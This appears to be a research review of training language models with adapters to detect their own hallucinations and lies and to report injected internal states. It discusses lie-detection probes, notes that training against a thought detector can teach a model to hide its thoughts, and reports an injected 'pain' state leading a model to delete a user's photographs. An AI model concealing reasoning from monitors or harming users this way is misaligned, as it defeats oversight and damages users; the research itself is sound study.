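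The first sum includes every token *i* separately, with tokens inside a labelled item weighted ten times as heavily as the rest. The second sum includes only the highest-scoring token in each labelled span *s*. During training, ω rises from 0 to 1, so by the end an invented item needs only one high-scoring token, while every token in a correct item must score low. An adapter can change the model to make a token stand out, whereas a probe on a frozen model has to find one that already does.

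The head is about 95% of the way through the network (layer 76 of 80 in the 70B model), and every layer below it has an adapter. The two main detectors were trained on about 25,000 answers from five models, so much of the text came from models other than the one being trained. For that text, the label is not directly connected to whether the model being trained would have guessed, so training rewarded any ability to tell true text from false.

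### Gains on four test sets

The table compares a linear probe on the frozen model with the same kind of probe plus an adapter. Recall is measured at a 10% false-positive rate.

| Test set | 8B AUC, frozen | 8B AUC, adapter | 70B AUC, frozen | 70B AUC, adapter | 70B recall, frozen | 70B recall, adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long answers) | 0.854 | 0.894 | 0.867 | 0.905 | 65% | 72% |
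| HealthBench (medical answers) | 0.856 | 0.896 | 0.873 | 0.906 | 65% | 71% |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.918 | 0.965 | 0.948 | 0.983 | 86% | 95% |
| MATH (worked solutions) | 0.845 | 0.885 | 0.864 | 0.875 | 69% | 65% |

Neither HealthBench nor MATH was in the training data. The adapter helped almost as much on HealthBench as on LongFact, which rules out memorized names as the main explanation. But the same annotator labelled both sets, so patterns in its labels could still account for the gain. The MATH labels depend on whether the final answer is correct, which makes MATH the only one of the four tests with both a new subject and a new source of labels.

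On MATH, the adapter raised the 70B model's AUC by only 0.011 and lowered its recall from 68.8% to 64.8%. The drop in recall may be chance, because the set has 500 problems, and if the model got a quarter of them wrong, four points of recall amount to five problems. The adapter raised the 8B model's recall on the same problems from 57% to 69%.

A frozen probe reaches 0.864 on mathematics even though it was trained on facts and trivia. Obeso and colleagues suggest that it may detect a broader signal of correctness. Solution length could also explain the result, because they scored each solution by its highest-scoring token. A longer solution has more chances of a high score, and models may well write longer solutions to problems they get wrong.

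No adapter was trained on arbitrary labels, so the selectivity of these detectors is unknown. Without that control, the best evidence about where the gain comes from is indirect.

Some evidence suggests that the base model already had the information. *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation* (Han, Band and colleagues) found that hidden states predict factual accuracy well in unmodified models with up to 405 billion parameters. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (Liang and Wang, 2025) used the LongFact annotations to train a small nonlinear network on the frozen activations of Qwen2.5-7B. The network had an AUC of 0.953 on LongFact, compared with 0.902 for their linear probe. That gain of 0.051 is close to the 0.056 by which an adapter raised the linear probe's AUC on the same model in the Obeso study. If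 both results hold, the adapter may mostly turn information that only a nonlinear probe could read into a form that a linear one can. But Liang and Wang report identical figures for AUC and accuracy in every row, so at least one of those columns is probably wrong. Their nonlinear probe also had a slightly lower AUC than the linear one on HealthBench.

A yes-or-no experiment also counts against the idea that an adapter can simply learn from labels which text looks invented. Obeso and colleagues asked the models whether a given sentence from their own long answer contained a hallucination, and got AUCs of only 0.58 to 0.68. Fine-tuning the models with LoRA to answer this question barely helped, but it should have helped much more if labels alone taught an adapter most of what it needed. However, this task is harder in one respect than scoring each token as it comes, because the model has to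 look back at a sentence it wrote earlier.

### Better detection and unchanged answers

Obeso and colleagues measured how well the penalty *R* preserves the 8B model's answers. In the table, KL divergence is the average change in next-token probabilities, the win rate is how often GPT-4.1 preferred the adapted model's answer to the original's, and MMLU is a broad exam.

| Setting | AUC | KL divergence | Win rate | MMLU |
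|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen probe | 0.854 | 0 | 50% | 70.9% |
| Adapter, no penalty | 0.894 | 0.105 | 36% | 63.4% |
| Adapter, weak next-token penalty (λ = 0.01) | 0.894 | 0.050 | 34% | 67.4% |
| Adapter, strong KL penalty (λ = 0.5) | 0.890 | 0.005 | 53% | 71.2% |

With the strong KL penalty, the adapter changed the outputs about 96% less and kept 90% of the gain in AUC. Most of the improvement in detection therefore requires almost no change in what the model writes. This doesn't show whether the adapter sharpened an existing signal or added a new one, because the penalty allows both.

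The main results use the weak penalty, and at that setting the 8B model lost about two thirds of its comparisons with the original. The AUCs were measured on text that the original model wrote. A detector used during generation would have to score the adapted model's text, which could differ a good deal.

The team ran one test of that kind, using the strong KL penalty. The model answered short factual questions, and the system replaced an answer with "I don't know" as soon as any token's score passed 0.5. For the 70B model, accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 28% to 50%, but the share of questions attempted fell from 76% to 19%. The detector therefore blocked about 83% of the wrong answers and 55% of the right ones.

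With the weak penalty, some adapted models also hedged more. One named the wrong referee for a match, as the original model had, but added that it could not confirm this. Another listed studies on collagen, then wrote in its references that it couldn't find them. Obeso and colleagues describe these as anecdotes, and saw the effect only when the head read the last layer. This may be because the model converts the last layer's activation directly into word probabilities, so shifting that activation along the probe's direction can change the words. These models may have begun to use the detector's signal, but nobody altered the signal to see whether the hedging would stop.

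### Scoring text that another model wrote

Obeso and colleagues trained a detector on each of five models, using only that model's answers, and tested each detector on the answers of all five. A detector's AUC on another model's text was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of its AUC on its own model's text. They conclude that the detectors mostly capture features of factuality that don't depend on the model.

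When Qwen processes a biography written by Llama, Qwen's detector has no access to Llama's activations, so it can't observe whether Llama recalled a birth year. It can still detect that the text resembles other invented text, or that Qwen recalls a different year. It can also detect that Qwen recalls nothing about the person, which makes it more likely that Llama didn't either.

If shared ignorance explained the result, the detectors could still be reading a memory signal, except that it would be the reader's memory and not the writer's. A rough calculation suggests that this isn't enough. Suppose two models would each invent 300 of 1,000 items. They both invent 200 of them, and each invents another 100 that the other gets right, so they agree on 80% of items, about as often as the models that Ashuach and colleagues compared. Suppose also that a detector reads only its own model's memory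 and has an AUC of 0.90 on its own model's text. On the other model's text, the reader's memory is blank for 200 of the 300 invented items and 100 of the 700 correct ones, so the AUC is

$$0.5 + 0.4\left(\frac{200}{300} - \frac{100}{700}\right) \approx 0.71$$

The factor 0.4 is how much better the detector does than guessing on its own model. For the detector to lose only 0.03 on the other model, the two models would have to agree on about 97% of items. So most of its performance across models probably comes from judging the text.

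Results by model size also suggest that access to the writer's internal state is not what matters most. If it were, each model's detector should have beaten the others on that model's own text. Instead, detectors on larger models did better on every model's text, and they found a small model's fabrications better than the small model's own detector did. Larger models also had larger adapters, however, which may account for some of their advantage.

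A detector may still use its own model's private state when it has access to it. It could rely on memory for its own model's text and on general knowledge for other text. Judging by general knowledge should also work worse on the model's own text, because a wrong date that the model has learned will match its knowledge. The detector's advantage of 0.02 to 0.04 on its own model's text may therefore understate how much the private state contributes.

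Kadavath and colleagues tested for private knowledge more directly, using two 12-billion-parameter models trained on different text. Each model's head receives only the question and estimates the probability that its own model will answer correctly. For questions that only model A got right, A's head gave an average probability of 0.463 and B's gave 0.409. For those that only B got right, B's head gave 0.477 and A's gave 0.408. The team then trained each model to predict its own success and the other model's. AUC averaged about 0.868 when a model predicted its own success and 0.855 when it predicted the other's. Both models predicted A's success equally well, and the whole difference came from predictions of B's success, which B made better than A did (0.872 against 0.846). Private knowledge seems to improve the predictions slightly.

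Some detectors don't use the activations of the model that wrote the text. *A Single Direction of Truth* describes a linear probe on a separate observer model that reads other models' text and flags statements unsupported by the context. The probe outperformed the baselines by 5 to 27 points. This is a sensible way to build a fact-checker, but it doesn't directly measure whether the model that wrote the text was guessing.

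### RAGognizer

Retrieval-augmented generation gives a model documents to answer from, but models sometimes ignore them and make something up. In *RAGognizer*, Ridder, Lessel and Schilling (2026) trained a head to detect this. They wrote questions about facts that appeared on Wikipedia too recently for the models to have learned them. Half the prompts included the passage with the answer, and the other half had only similar passages without the answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash then compared 18,492 responses with their passages and marked the unsupported tokens.

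The head is a small neural network on the middle layer. Training minimizes the next-token loss plus the detection loss, weighted equally, and the gradients of both reach the adapter. In Llama-2-7B, the AUC for separating unsupported from supported tokens at that layer rose from 0.789 to 0.896. Fine-tuning on correct answers without a detection loss did not improve separation, and worsened it in Llama-3.1-8B. With observer models, however, the AI infrastructure company Baseten found that fine-tuning Gemma-2-9B on correct text alone raised the F1 score of a newly fitted probe from 0.75 to 0.89 (F1 combines recall with the share of alarms that are right). At least some gains from fine-tuning can therefore occur without hallucination labels shaping the model.

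Unlike the adapters with a strong KL penalty, this one greatly changed the model's behavior. Llama-2-7B hallucinated in 13% of its responses, down from 57%, and declined to answer 45% of questions, up from 23%. Exactly half of the questions had no answer in the passages. Ridder and colleagues attribute the change to the better separation inside the model, but this is uncertain because the next-token loss also changes what the model writes. Their comparison with text-only training doesn't isolate the effect of the detection loss, because the text-only run used reference answers, while the detection labels belong to model-written responses.

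Like *A Single Direction of Truth*, this study examines whether a supplied text supports a response. The prompt contains everything needed to judge this, so the detector needs no access to a private state. The best-known version of the detector is part of a Qwen model and reached a token-level AUC of 0.933 on responses by Llama and Mistral models.

Ridder and colleagues also compared their detector, RAGognizer, with one from the Obeso study on questions where documents could conflict with a model's memory. When the documents agreed with what the models had presumably memorized, both detectors did well, with AUCs of 0.961 for RAGognizer and 0.974 for the Obeso detector. When the documents contradicted it, RAGognizer's AUC fell to 0.938 and the Obeso detector's to 0.851. With no documents, the Obeso detector led by 0.723 to 0.693. Each detector had the higher AUC when the test matched how its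 training labels defined hallucination. The detectors are built into different models, which may explain part of the difference, but the labels seem to have determined at least some of what each one measures.

The study did not include training on arbitrary labels. Removing the next-token loss and moving the head to the last layer raised the Qwen detector's AUC from 0.927 to 0.937. How well the detector separates the classes therefore depends partly on how freely training can rearrange the activations.

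### A vector that creates its own clusters

Park and colleagues plot the activations of truthful and hallucinated answers with and without their trained steering vector, the Truthfulness Separator Vector. The activations overlap in the unmodified model and form two distinct clusters when the vector is added. The vector is trained to produce this separation, so the clusters do not show how the model organizes truth.

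The method scales each final activation to length 1, giving a vector *r*, and keeps a center for each class, μ_T for truthful and μ_H for hallucinated answers. The probability that an answer is truthful is

$$p(\text{truthful}) = \frac{e^{\kappa\,\mu_T\cdot r}}{e^{\kappa\,\mu_T\cdot r} + e^{\kappa\,\mu_H\cdot r}}$$

where κ controls how sharply the probability changes. Training adjusts the vector *v* to make this high for truthful answers and low for hallucinated ones, which moves each *r* towards its own center and away from the other. The centers then move to the new averages of their classes, and the process repeats. Two clusters among the training answers show only that the optimization worked. Two clusters among new answers show that something in the activations predicts the labels, but the model need not have had separate clusters before.

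Park and colleagues argue that reshaping the activations is essential. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, their method has an AUC of 0.842 in Llama-3.1-8B. Without the vector, comparing activations with the two centers gives 0.522, barely better than guessing. But a classifier trained on the same model's unmodified activations, with many more labels, reaches 0.782. The unmodified activations therefore already contained much of the information, but comparing them with the two centers recovered little of it.

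The vector's small size also suggests that the method sharpens information the base model already had. The vector has about 4,000 numbers and is the same for every text, so it can't store facts about particular questions. The team trained it on 32 labelled examples, plus 128 answers that the method labelled itself, and used another 100 labelled examples to choose settings. A yes-or-no label carries at most one bit, so the 132 labels the team supplied can't have provided more than 132 bits, far too little to teach a model which answers to hundreds of questions are true. An adapter with over 800 times as many parameters, trained the same way, did no better, with an AUC of 0.836. A vector trained on TruthfulQA had an AUC of 0.798 on TriviaQA, close to the 0.840 of one trained on TriviaQA itself.

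However, a few bits are enough to pick out a feature, and it could be the wrong one. For example, a feature representing "this is a popular misconception" would separate many of the answers in TruthfulQA. The vector is unlikely to have installed much, because the labels carry limited information, but this limit does not show what the vector amplified.

### Training a model to lie detectably

Researchers sometimes call training a model against a detector of its thoughts the "most forbidden technique", because the model may learn to hide those thoughts. The blog post *Inverting the Most Forbidden Technique* describes a small experiment that does the reverse, training a model so that a detector can catch its lies more easily.

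One experiment fitted a linear probe to Llama 3.1 8B on role-play scenarios in which the model had a reason to lie. The probe was then frozen, and LoRA training changed the model to lower the probe's error on the same scenarios. A KL penalty was meant to keep the model's outputs close to those of the original model. In an earlier attempt without the penalty, the model soon stopped writing coherent text.

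Training improved detection on role-play scenarios that the model had not trained on, so the adapter had not just memorized examples. But detection got worse on other kinds of deception, such as false statements that followed an instruction to be dishonest. The frozen probe had worked well on those, though it had already failed on a scenario about insider trading. Halving the adapter's rank from 64 to 32 kept the improvement on role-play but recovered only part of the loss on other kinds of deception.

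If the adapter had amplified a general signal of lying, detection should have improved on the other kinds of deception too. The experimenter thinks the adapter may have strengthened either something that merely accompanies lying in the role-play scenarios or a real aspect of deception that is rare elsewhere, and puts the odds at 5 to 1 in favor of the first. Either explanation would fit the result of Yoo and Skapars, whose frozen probe also used a direction that came from role-play data and worked less well on other deception. In this experiment, training also changed the model to strengthen such a direction.

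The experiment used one model and a small dataset, and the probe couldn't adjust to changes in the model. The signs of other kinds of lying may still be present in a different direction from the probe's, which a new probe fitted to the tuned model could reveal. A reader suggested tuning the model towards a probe with a random direction to show how much of the improvement any direction could produce. The post reports no such test.

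The adapters in the Obeso study kept their gains on medical answers, so this narrowing isn't inevitable. Those detectors were trained on far more varied text, and each head could adjust along with its adapter. Lies may also differ from one another more than invented facts do.

### The trace of the adapter itself

Even fine-tuning on irrelevant data changes a model's activations in ways a probe can detect. Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, used LoRA to fine-tune two copies of a model on random sets of examples, chosen without regard to whether the answers were true. A linear probe distinguished the two copies' activations with an AUC of about 0.99 to 1.00, starting at the first layer. The result was the same for all five models tested, which had 1.4 to 9 billion parameters.

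In a study of dishonesty, Zolfaghari trained one copy of each model on correct answers and another on plausible wrong ones. A probe separated the two copies almost perfectly, whereas before fine-tuning, probes separated the correct from the wrong answers with AUCs of 0.72 to 0.84. In the control, two copies trained on unrelated data were just as easy to tell apart, so the near-perfect score doesn't establish that the probe found a strong "dishonesty" feature.

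In the Llama model, the two signals overlapped slightly, but more than expected by chance. The direction that separated the honest copy from the dishonest one had an average absolute cosine similarity of 0.038 with the direction of the adapter trace, compared with about 0.012 for two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space. Removing the trace made the honesty probes less confident, raising their log loss by between 4% and 23%. The honesty direction was also fragile to rewording. Its AUC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59 when Zolfaghari reworded the questions.

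This trace does not by itself inflate the results for detectors like those of Obeso and colleagues, which run every token through the same adapter. If the adapter shifts all activations by the same amount, every score changes equally and the ranking stays the same. The trace can inflate results when the adapter differs between the classes. For example, if a researcher collects lies from a model fine-tuned to lie and honest answers from the original model, a probe can score almost perfectly by recognizing the fine-tuning, but it will then fail on a lie told by the original model. Similarly, a probe that distinguishes a base model's activations from those of its adapted version shows only that training changed something, which any training would do.

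## Models trained to report states injected into them

The labels for hallucination detectors record whether a text is true, not whether the model was guessing. By contrast, an experimenter who adds a steering vector to a model's activations knows which vector she added, at which layer and how strongly, and nothing in the prompt indicates it. If the model then reports that someone has put the idea of bread into its activations, she can check the report against what she did.

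### Four criteria and a 20% success rate

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, used injection to test whether Anthropic's Claude models can introspect without special training. He sets four criteria for a model's description of its internal state:

- *Accuracy.* The description is correct.
- *Grounding.* The description depends causally on the state, so a different state would have led to a different description. A model that calls itself a transformer because it was trained to do so gives an accurate description without grounding.
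- *Internality.* The influence doesn't pass through the model's own output. A model that sees it has mentioned bread three times and infers an obsession with bread fails this criterion.
- *Metacognitive representation.* The model represents the fact that it is in the state before it reports it. If an injected "love" vector makes a model complete "I am thinking about" with "love", the vector may only have pushed out a word.

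For each of 50 words, Lindsey recorded a model's activation after "Tell me about [word]" and subtracted its average activation for other words. He told the model that researchers could inject thoughts, added one of these vectors to its activations, and asked whether it detected a thought and what the thought was about. He counted a trial as a success only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the word and then named the word correctly. This order matters for the fourth criterion, because pushing the model towards the word "bread" doesn't by itself make it answer "yes". Lindsey says he did not directly show metacognitive representation.

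Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the study, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength. None of the production models reported a thought in 100 trials without an injection. Injecting concept vectors also didn't make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" to unrelated questions whose correct answer was "no". Random vectors had to match the length of a concept vector at four times the usual strength before the model reported anything, and then it did so in only 9 of 100 trials.

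Detecting an injection and identifying it may be separate abilities. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with two large open-weight models. When Qwen3-235B reported an injection but named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time. They conclude that the models notice an anomaly without access to its content, and that they name the right concept mostly because steering makes them talk about it. Even the reports of detection warrant caution, because at many layers Qwen said "yes" as often when asked whether *another* model had received an injection. At the better layers it said "yes" more often about itself, but at one of these settings it also claimed, in 29% of trials, to feel as though it had hands.

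### Training on 500 concepts

Fonseca Rivera and Africa turned this unreliable ability into a trained-in detector. They built vectors for 500 concepts much as Lindsey did and injected them at six strengths, about two-thirds of the way through each model. In half of the detection examples, they injected a concept and trained the model to name it. In a quarter, the prompt suggested a different concept from the injected one. In an eighth, they injected a random vector of the same length, and in the last eighth they injected nothing. They added an equal number of ordinary instruction-following examples to preserve the model's other abilities, and trained a rank-32 LoRA adapter on the mixture.

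The table shows how often seven chat models reported an injection when the researchers injected one of 121 new concepts, and how often the adapted models named the concept.

| Model | Detection, base model | Detection, adapted model | Correct concept, adapted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 71.2% |
| QwQ 32B | 5.8% | 94.8% | 70.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% | 78.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.7% | 86.9% | 68.5% |
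| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.6% | 85.5% | 71.4% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 38.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 29.1% |

In the main trials, none of the adapted models reported an injection when nothing had been injected. In a separate test that varied the injection's position, Gemma's false-positive rate was 4% to 6%, so the zero rate may not hold in every setting.

Fonseca Rivera and Africa explain why a model should be able to learn this. Suppose the activation *h* at the injection site varies from prompt to prompt around a mean μ with covariance Σ. If someone adds a known vector *v* at strength α, the best detector computes

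$$s = v^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)$$

and how well it separates injected from ordinary activations depends on the signal-to-noise ratio

$$\text{SNR} = \alpha\sqrt{v^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}v}$$

With a threshold that gives 1% false positives, this detector catches 9% of injections at a ratio of 1, 37% at 2 and 95% at 4. Detection should therefore rise steeply with strength, and in Gemma it rose from 0% at strength 0.5 to 56% at 1 and 94% at 2.

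The calculation explains why training can work, but it doesn't imply that the base model recognized injections in any sense. The formula also doesn't require *v* to mean anything, so a detector could learn to respond to a meaningless vector just as well.

### Noise that counts as normal

The adapted Gemma correctly rejected random vectors in 94% of trials. Fonseca Rivera and Africa take this as evidence that it responds to meaning and not to any disturbance, but they had also trained it to reject noise. In the noise trials used for training, they altered the model's activations and taught it to deny the change with answers such as "My activation space appears normal."

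The detector therefore comes closer to detecting concept vectors like the ones in training than to detecting any change to the model's activations. Tests with other vectors support this description. The team computed concept vectors by several other methods, gave them all the same length and measured their cosine similarity to vectors made by the method used in training. Vectors from logistic regression had a similarity of 0.856, and the model detected 91% of them. Vectors from ridge regression had a similarity of 0.699, and the model detected 64%. Vectors from principal component analysis, which finds the direction of greatest variation, had a similarity of 0.287, and the model detected 1%. Across all the methods, the correlation between similarity and detection rate was above 0.9.

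The prompt also affects the reports, though less than the injection does. When the prompt named the wrong concept, Gemma still identified the injected one in 89% of trials. When the system prompt set a different topic for the conversation, the rate fell to 70%.

Training also damaged the models. Gemma's score on MMLU fell from 73.9% to 51.1%, and its score on school mathematics problems fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. Halving the adapter's strength restored most of both scores (to 70.9% and 78.1%) but cut detection from 95% to 43%. Even without steering, Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 23% of harmful requests after training, up from 1% before. The Qwen models lost less general ability than Gemma, but the adapters clearly changed much more than the models' reports of injections.

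Detecting an injection didn't help the models resist it. When the team injected vectors for wrong answers to factual questions, all five models tested gave those answers more often after training. Gemma's rate rose from 14.1% to 39.6%. Part of the increase arose because strong injections often made the base models write nonsense, which didn't count as the wrong answer. Still, nothing suggests that the models used the detection signal for anything except the report, whereas a belief-like representation should inform other behavior too.

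### From the vector to the word "Yes"

To see how the report arises, Fonseca Rivera and Africa injected concept vectors into Gemma at layer 28 and measured how the activations differed from those without an injection, from that layer through the final one, layer 41. They averaged the layer 41 differences over the training concepts and called the result the detection direction. For 18 new concepts, the cosine similarity between the difference in activations and this direction rose steadily from about 0.2 at layer 28 to about 0.75 at layer 41.

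They then fitted a single affine map, which consists of a matrix *A* and a constant vector *b*, to predict the difference at layer 41 from the injected vector:

$$\hat\Delta = Av + b$$

For new concepts, the predicted difference had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the actual difference, compared with 0.44 for a prediction that only rescaled *v*. Adding the predicted difference directly at layer 41 gave a detection probability of 0.503, almost the same as a normal injection at layer 28 (0.502). Adding *v* itself at layer 41 gave 0.326, slightly below the probability with no injection.

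With the adapter off, an affine map predicted the differences almost as well as with it on (0.79 against 0.83). But the adapted model didn't report an injection when the team added the base map's predictions to it. They conclude that training redirected a computation the base model already had, rather than building a new one.

The similar map is weak evidence that the base model had a role in detecting injections. The residual stream carries any added vector through all the later layers, and if those layers respond roughly linearly to moderate changes, an affine map will fit fairly well whatever the vectors mean. An adapter trained to answer "yes" only for a random subset of the 500 concepts would have started from exactly the same map in the base model.

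The shared direction is also less surprising than it seems, because an activation at the final layer is about to become a word. The adapted model answers "yes" to many different injected concepts and "no" without an injection, so the differences between the two cases must have a lot in common. For the concept "anger", the predicted difference strongly pushes the output towards "Yes" and away from "No". The gradual rise across layers is more informative, because it suggests that many layers contribute. The team could eliminate the detection signal only by freezing the attention outputs of all of layers 29 to 41.

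In these experiments, training probably sharpened an existing signal for naming the concept, since a vector for "London" already makes an unmodified model more likely to talk about London. The affine map doesn't settle whether the base model also had some unexpressed form of the yes-or-no judgment.

### Finding the altered sentence

Yes-or-no questions can give misleading results in small models. In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) injected vectors into an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and asked it whether it detected a thought. They also asked it unrelated questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater. The injection raised the logit for "Yes" relative to "No" by almost the same amount for both kinds of question (with a correlation of 0.999 across 40 combinations of layer and strength), so the apparent detections came from a general push towards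 "yes".

Their alternative is to show the model ten neutral sentences, inject a vector into the activations of one of them, and ask which one it was. A bias towards answering "yes" doesn't improve accuracy on this task, and guessing is right 10% of the time. They trained LoRA adapters on the task using concept vectors injected at random layers. On concepts it had not seen in training, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters improved from 9.6% to 60.6% accuracy, averaged over layers and injection strengths. Training on random vectors instead raised accuracy to only 14.9%.

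Hahami and colleagues describe the training as unlocking a latent capacity. This description fits their larger models better than the smallest one. Before training, the models with 3 and 8 billion parameters already scored 100% at their best combination of layer and strength, so training may have extended an existing ability to more settings. Training raised their average scores from 14.4% to 34.7% and from 16.8% to 28.3%, respectively. The smallest model's best score before training was 15.4%, so there is little sign that it had a latent capacity.

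They also report that the skill transferred to a new task, in which the model has to identify which of two sentences received the stronger injection. With the version of training that helped most, the smallest model's average rose from 30.2% to 52.2%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. It reached 100% at its best setting, so the skill transferred in some settings and the model did worse than chance in others.

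A model could learn to find the altered sentence without representing anything about its own activations. Adding a "trumpets" vector to the activations for a sentence about the weather probably makes them resemble those for a sentence about trumpets, so the adapter may have learned to pick the sentence whose topic doesn't fit. To test this, a researcher could write "trumpets" into one of the sentences, inject nothing, and see whether the model picks that sentence as often as it picks an injected one.

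### An injected pain state

Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, asked whether models report a state that they already represent and that affects their behavior. Earlier research had found a direction in several open-weight models that separates descriptions of pain from descriptions of sadness, fear and other unpleasant states. Ferrara added this direction to the activations of Qwen2.5-32B and had the model choose between a button that deletes the user's photographs and one that turns on a desk lamp. The model never deleted the photographs without an injection, but did so in 80% of trials with the pain direction and in 29% with a sadness direction.

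In the main experiment, Ferrara added the pain direction while a model read a neutral task and wrote its answer. He then asked the model whether anything had changed, and gave it the options of pain, sadness, fear, an unemotional push and nothing. As a control, he asked the same question about the same transcript without adding the direction, to measure how much the model could infer from its own altered words.

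The untrained models almost never named the state. With the smaller models (7 and 8 billion parameters), no report named pain in 35 of the 36 combinations of model, wording and strength that Ferrara tested. In the other, the model named pain in 4 of 120 trials, compared with 3 of 120 from the text alone. Qwen2.5-32B didn't name pain in any of 2,880 trials. Keeping the vector on while the model answered the question raised the rate to at most 1.9% at about the strength used in the earlier research. At a much higher strength, models often wrote distressed prose instead of answering, but they did the same when Ferrara asked them to judge a neutral passage.

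The information had nevertheless reached the place where the model forms its report. A linear probe on the last activation before the answer separated pain from sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy. Its accuracy was 58% to 77% on the transcripts without the vector.

Ferrara then used 80 tasks to train a rank-16 adapter to name the state. He gave the model the same transcript in every condition so the text could not reveal the answer. On 40 new tasks, the adapted 7- and 8-billion-parameter models named the correct state every time, including when he asked a first-person question that was not in the training data. Without the adapter, the same models named pain, sadness and fear in 0% of trials.

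A perfect score shows that information about the state was available at the report position, and that a small change to the weights can turn that information into the right word. The probe had already shown the first. Neither result shows that the base model could have reported the state but did not. The adapter may have supplied the whole connection between the state and the word. If so, Ferrara could probably have trained the adapter just as easily to call the pain state "joy". He acknowledges that the adapter might create a reporting computation instead of revealing one.

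Results on new states suggest that the connection was narrow. Ferrara trained adapters on six directions (pain, fear, joy, ocean, bread and a random one) and tested them on five others. When asked the question used in training, Qwen2.5-7B named the new states correctly in 0% to 6% of trials, and Llama never did. Qwen labelled sadness as pain every time and anger as fear in 70% of trials. Pain and fear were the trained directions closest to sadness and anger, with cosine similarities of 0.51 and 0.53 respectively. For calm, Qwen reported no state.

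If the base models had a general but unused ability to put internal states into words, training them to report pain should also have helped them report sadness. But Ferrara points out that training never rewarded the names of the new states, so the adapter may have learned to avoid them. When asked the first-person question, Qwen named anger correctly in 51% of trials, which suggests that this avoidance partly explains the failure to name new states.

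The number of trained states probably matters too. Most of Fonseca Rivera and Africa's models learned from 500 concepts and then named around 70% of new ones. An adapter trained on six directions can do well by memorizing six associations, while training on 500 more strongly favors learning a general mapping from vectors to words. Training can still create a general mapping, so wide transfer doesn't prove that the base model already had one.

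### Privileged access and second-order computation

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sets two conditions for introspection. The first is privileged access, which means that the report depends on internal states beyond what the input reveals. The second is second-order computation, which means that the report comes from a representation, such as "my answer was a guess", that is about another internal state, rather than from that state alone.

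Experiments can fail the first condition even when their labels come from a model's own activations. In one earlier study, researchers sorted a model's activations into two groups and showed that the model could learn from examples to predict a new sentence's group. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the model's representations of the input words before any layer had processed them in context. These classifiers predicted the groups at least as well as the model did, so the task didn't require access to later activations.

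Injection meets the first condition by design, but not the second. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the length of an activation passes a threshold. Its reports could be reliable and would depend directly and causally on the internal state, but the rule doesn't represent the activation as an activation.

Singh and colleagues tested what the reports of untrained models respond to by adding a "gaslight" condition, in which they injected nothing but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B had reproduced Lindsey's pattern of some correct detections and very few false alarms. When the only choices were an injection or nothing, both also reported injections in many of the gaslight trials. When a third answer was added for manipulation through the prompt, Llama performed near chance and favored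 the injection answer, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. The reports seem to reflect that something is unusual, whatever its source.

This test is demanding, because a person can notice an intrusive thought without knowing where it came from. Singh and colleagues accept that a genuine monitor might not identify the source of a state, and that a model could pass their test by detecting a simple signature of an injection. They conclude only that passing Lindsey's version doesn't show that a model is sensitive to interventions on activations in particular.

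They left fine-tuned models out of their experiments because fine-tuning may install a mechanism for the task instead of revealing a general capacity. They also expect that training could teach models to distinguish injections from prompts. Excluding fine-tuned models is sensible for studying what ordinary models can do, but it doesn't resolve the attribution problem for trained models.

Their suggestions for stronger evidence still apply to trained models. A representation of "my processing is abnormal" should respond to many kinds of abnormality, other parts of the model should use it, and researchers should be able to separate the abnormality from the cue that triggers the report. Fonseca Rivera and Africa's models do badly on the first two criteria. They deny injections of random vectors, and they become easier to steer. Ignoring random vectors is no failure if the models are only claimed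 to detect concept vectors, but that claim isn't about abnormal processing. Nobody has tested the third criterion on these models with a prompt-only condition. Fonseca Rivera and Africa's trials with misleading text always included an injected vector.

Another approach is to look for a mechanism shared by a model's self-reports and the decisions they describe. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau measured how much the two relied on the same parts of an adapter. They found more overlap in models that reported accurately (a similarity of 0.34) than in those that didn't (0.08).

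### Detection that appears in preference training

Ordinary chat models seem to gain the ability to detect injections during direct preference optimization (DPO), a stage of chat training that uses pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, tested OLMo-3.1-32B, which has public checkpoints from each training stage. After pretraining, and again after supervised fine-tuning (training to imitate example answers), the model had a high rate of false alarms and couldn't tell whether a state had been injected. After DPO, the next stage, false alarms fell to about zero and the model still detected some injections.

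To isolate the cause, the team trained adapters on the supervised checkpoint with 5,000 preference pairs. The table shows the rate of true detections minus the rate of false ones.

| Training | True minus false detections, in points |
|---|---|
| None (supervised checkpoint) | −11.5 |
| Imitating the preferred answers | −13.5 |
| DPO | +14.4 |
| DPO, shuffled | +0.6 |
| DPO, preferences reversed | −21.8 |

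The contrast between better and worse answers seems to matter more than the content of the better ones. No particular subject in the preference data was necessary.

In Gemma 3 27B, the team found features in the later layers that promote a default "No" to the question about injected thoughts. An injection activates many features in the layers just after it, and these suppress the later features, so the model can answer "Yes". The suppression is much weaker in the pretrained model, so the team thinks post-training created this mechanism rather than bringing out an existing one.

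The chat model therefore has the ability before any adapter is trained, but acquired it through preference training after pretraining. The ability still differs from that of an adapter trained on injections, because the preference training was not aimed at detecting them.

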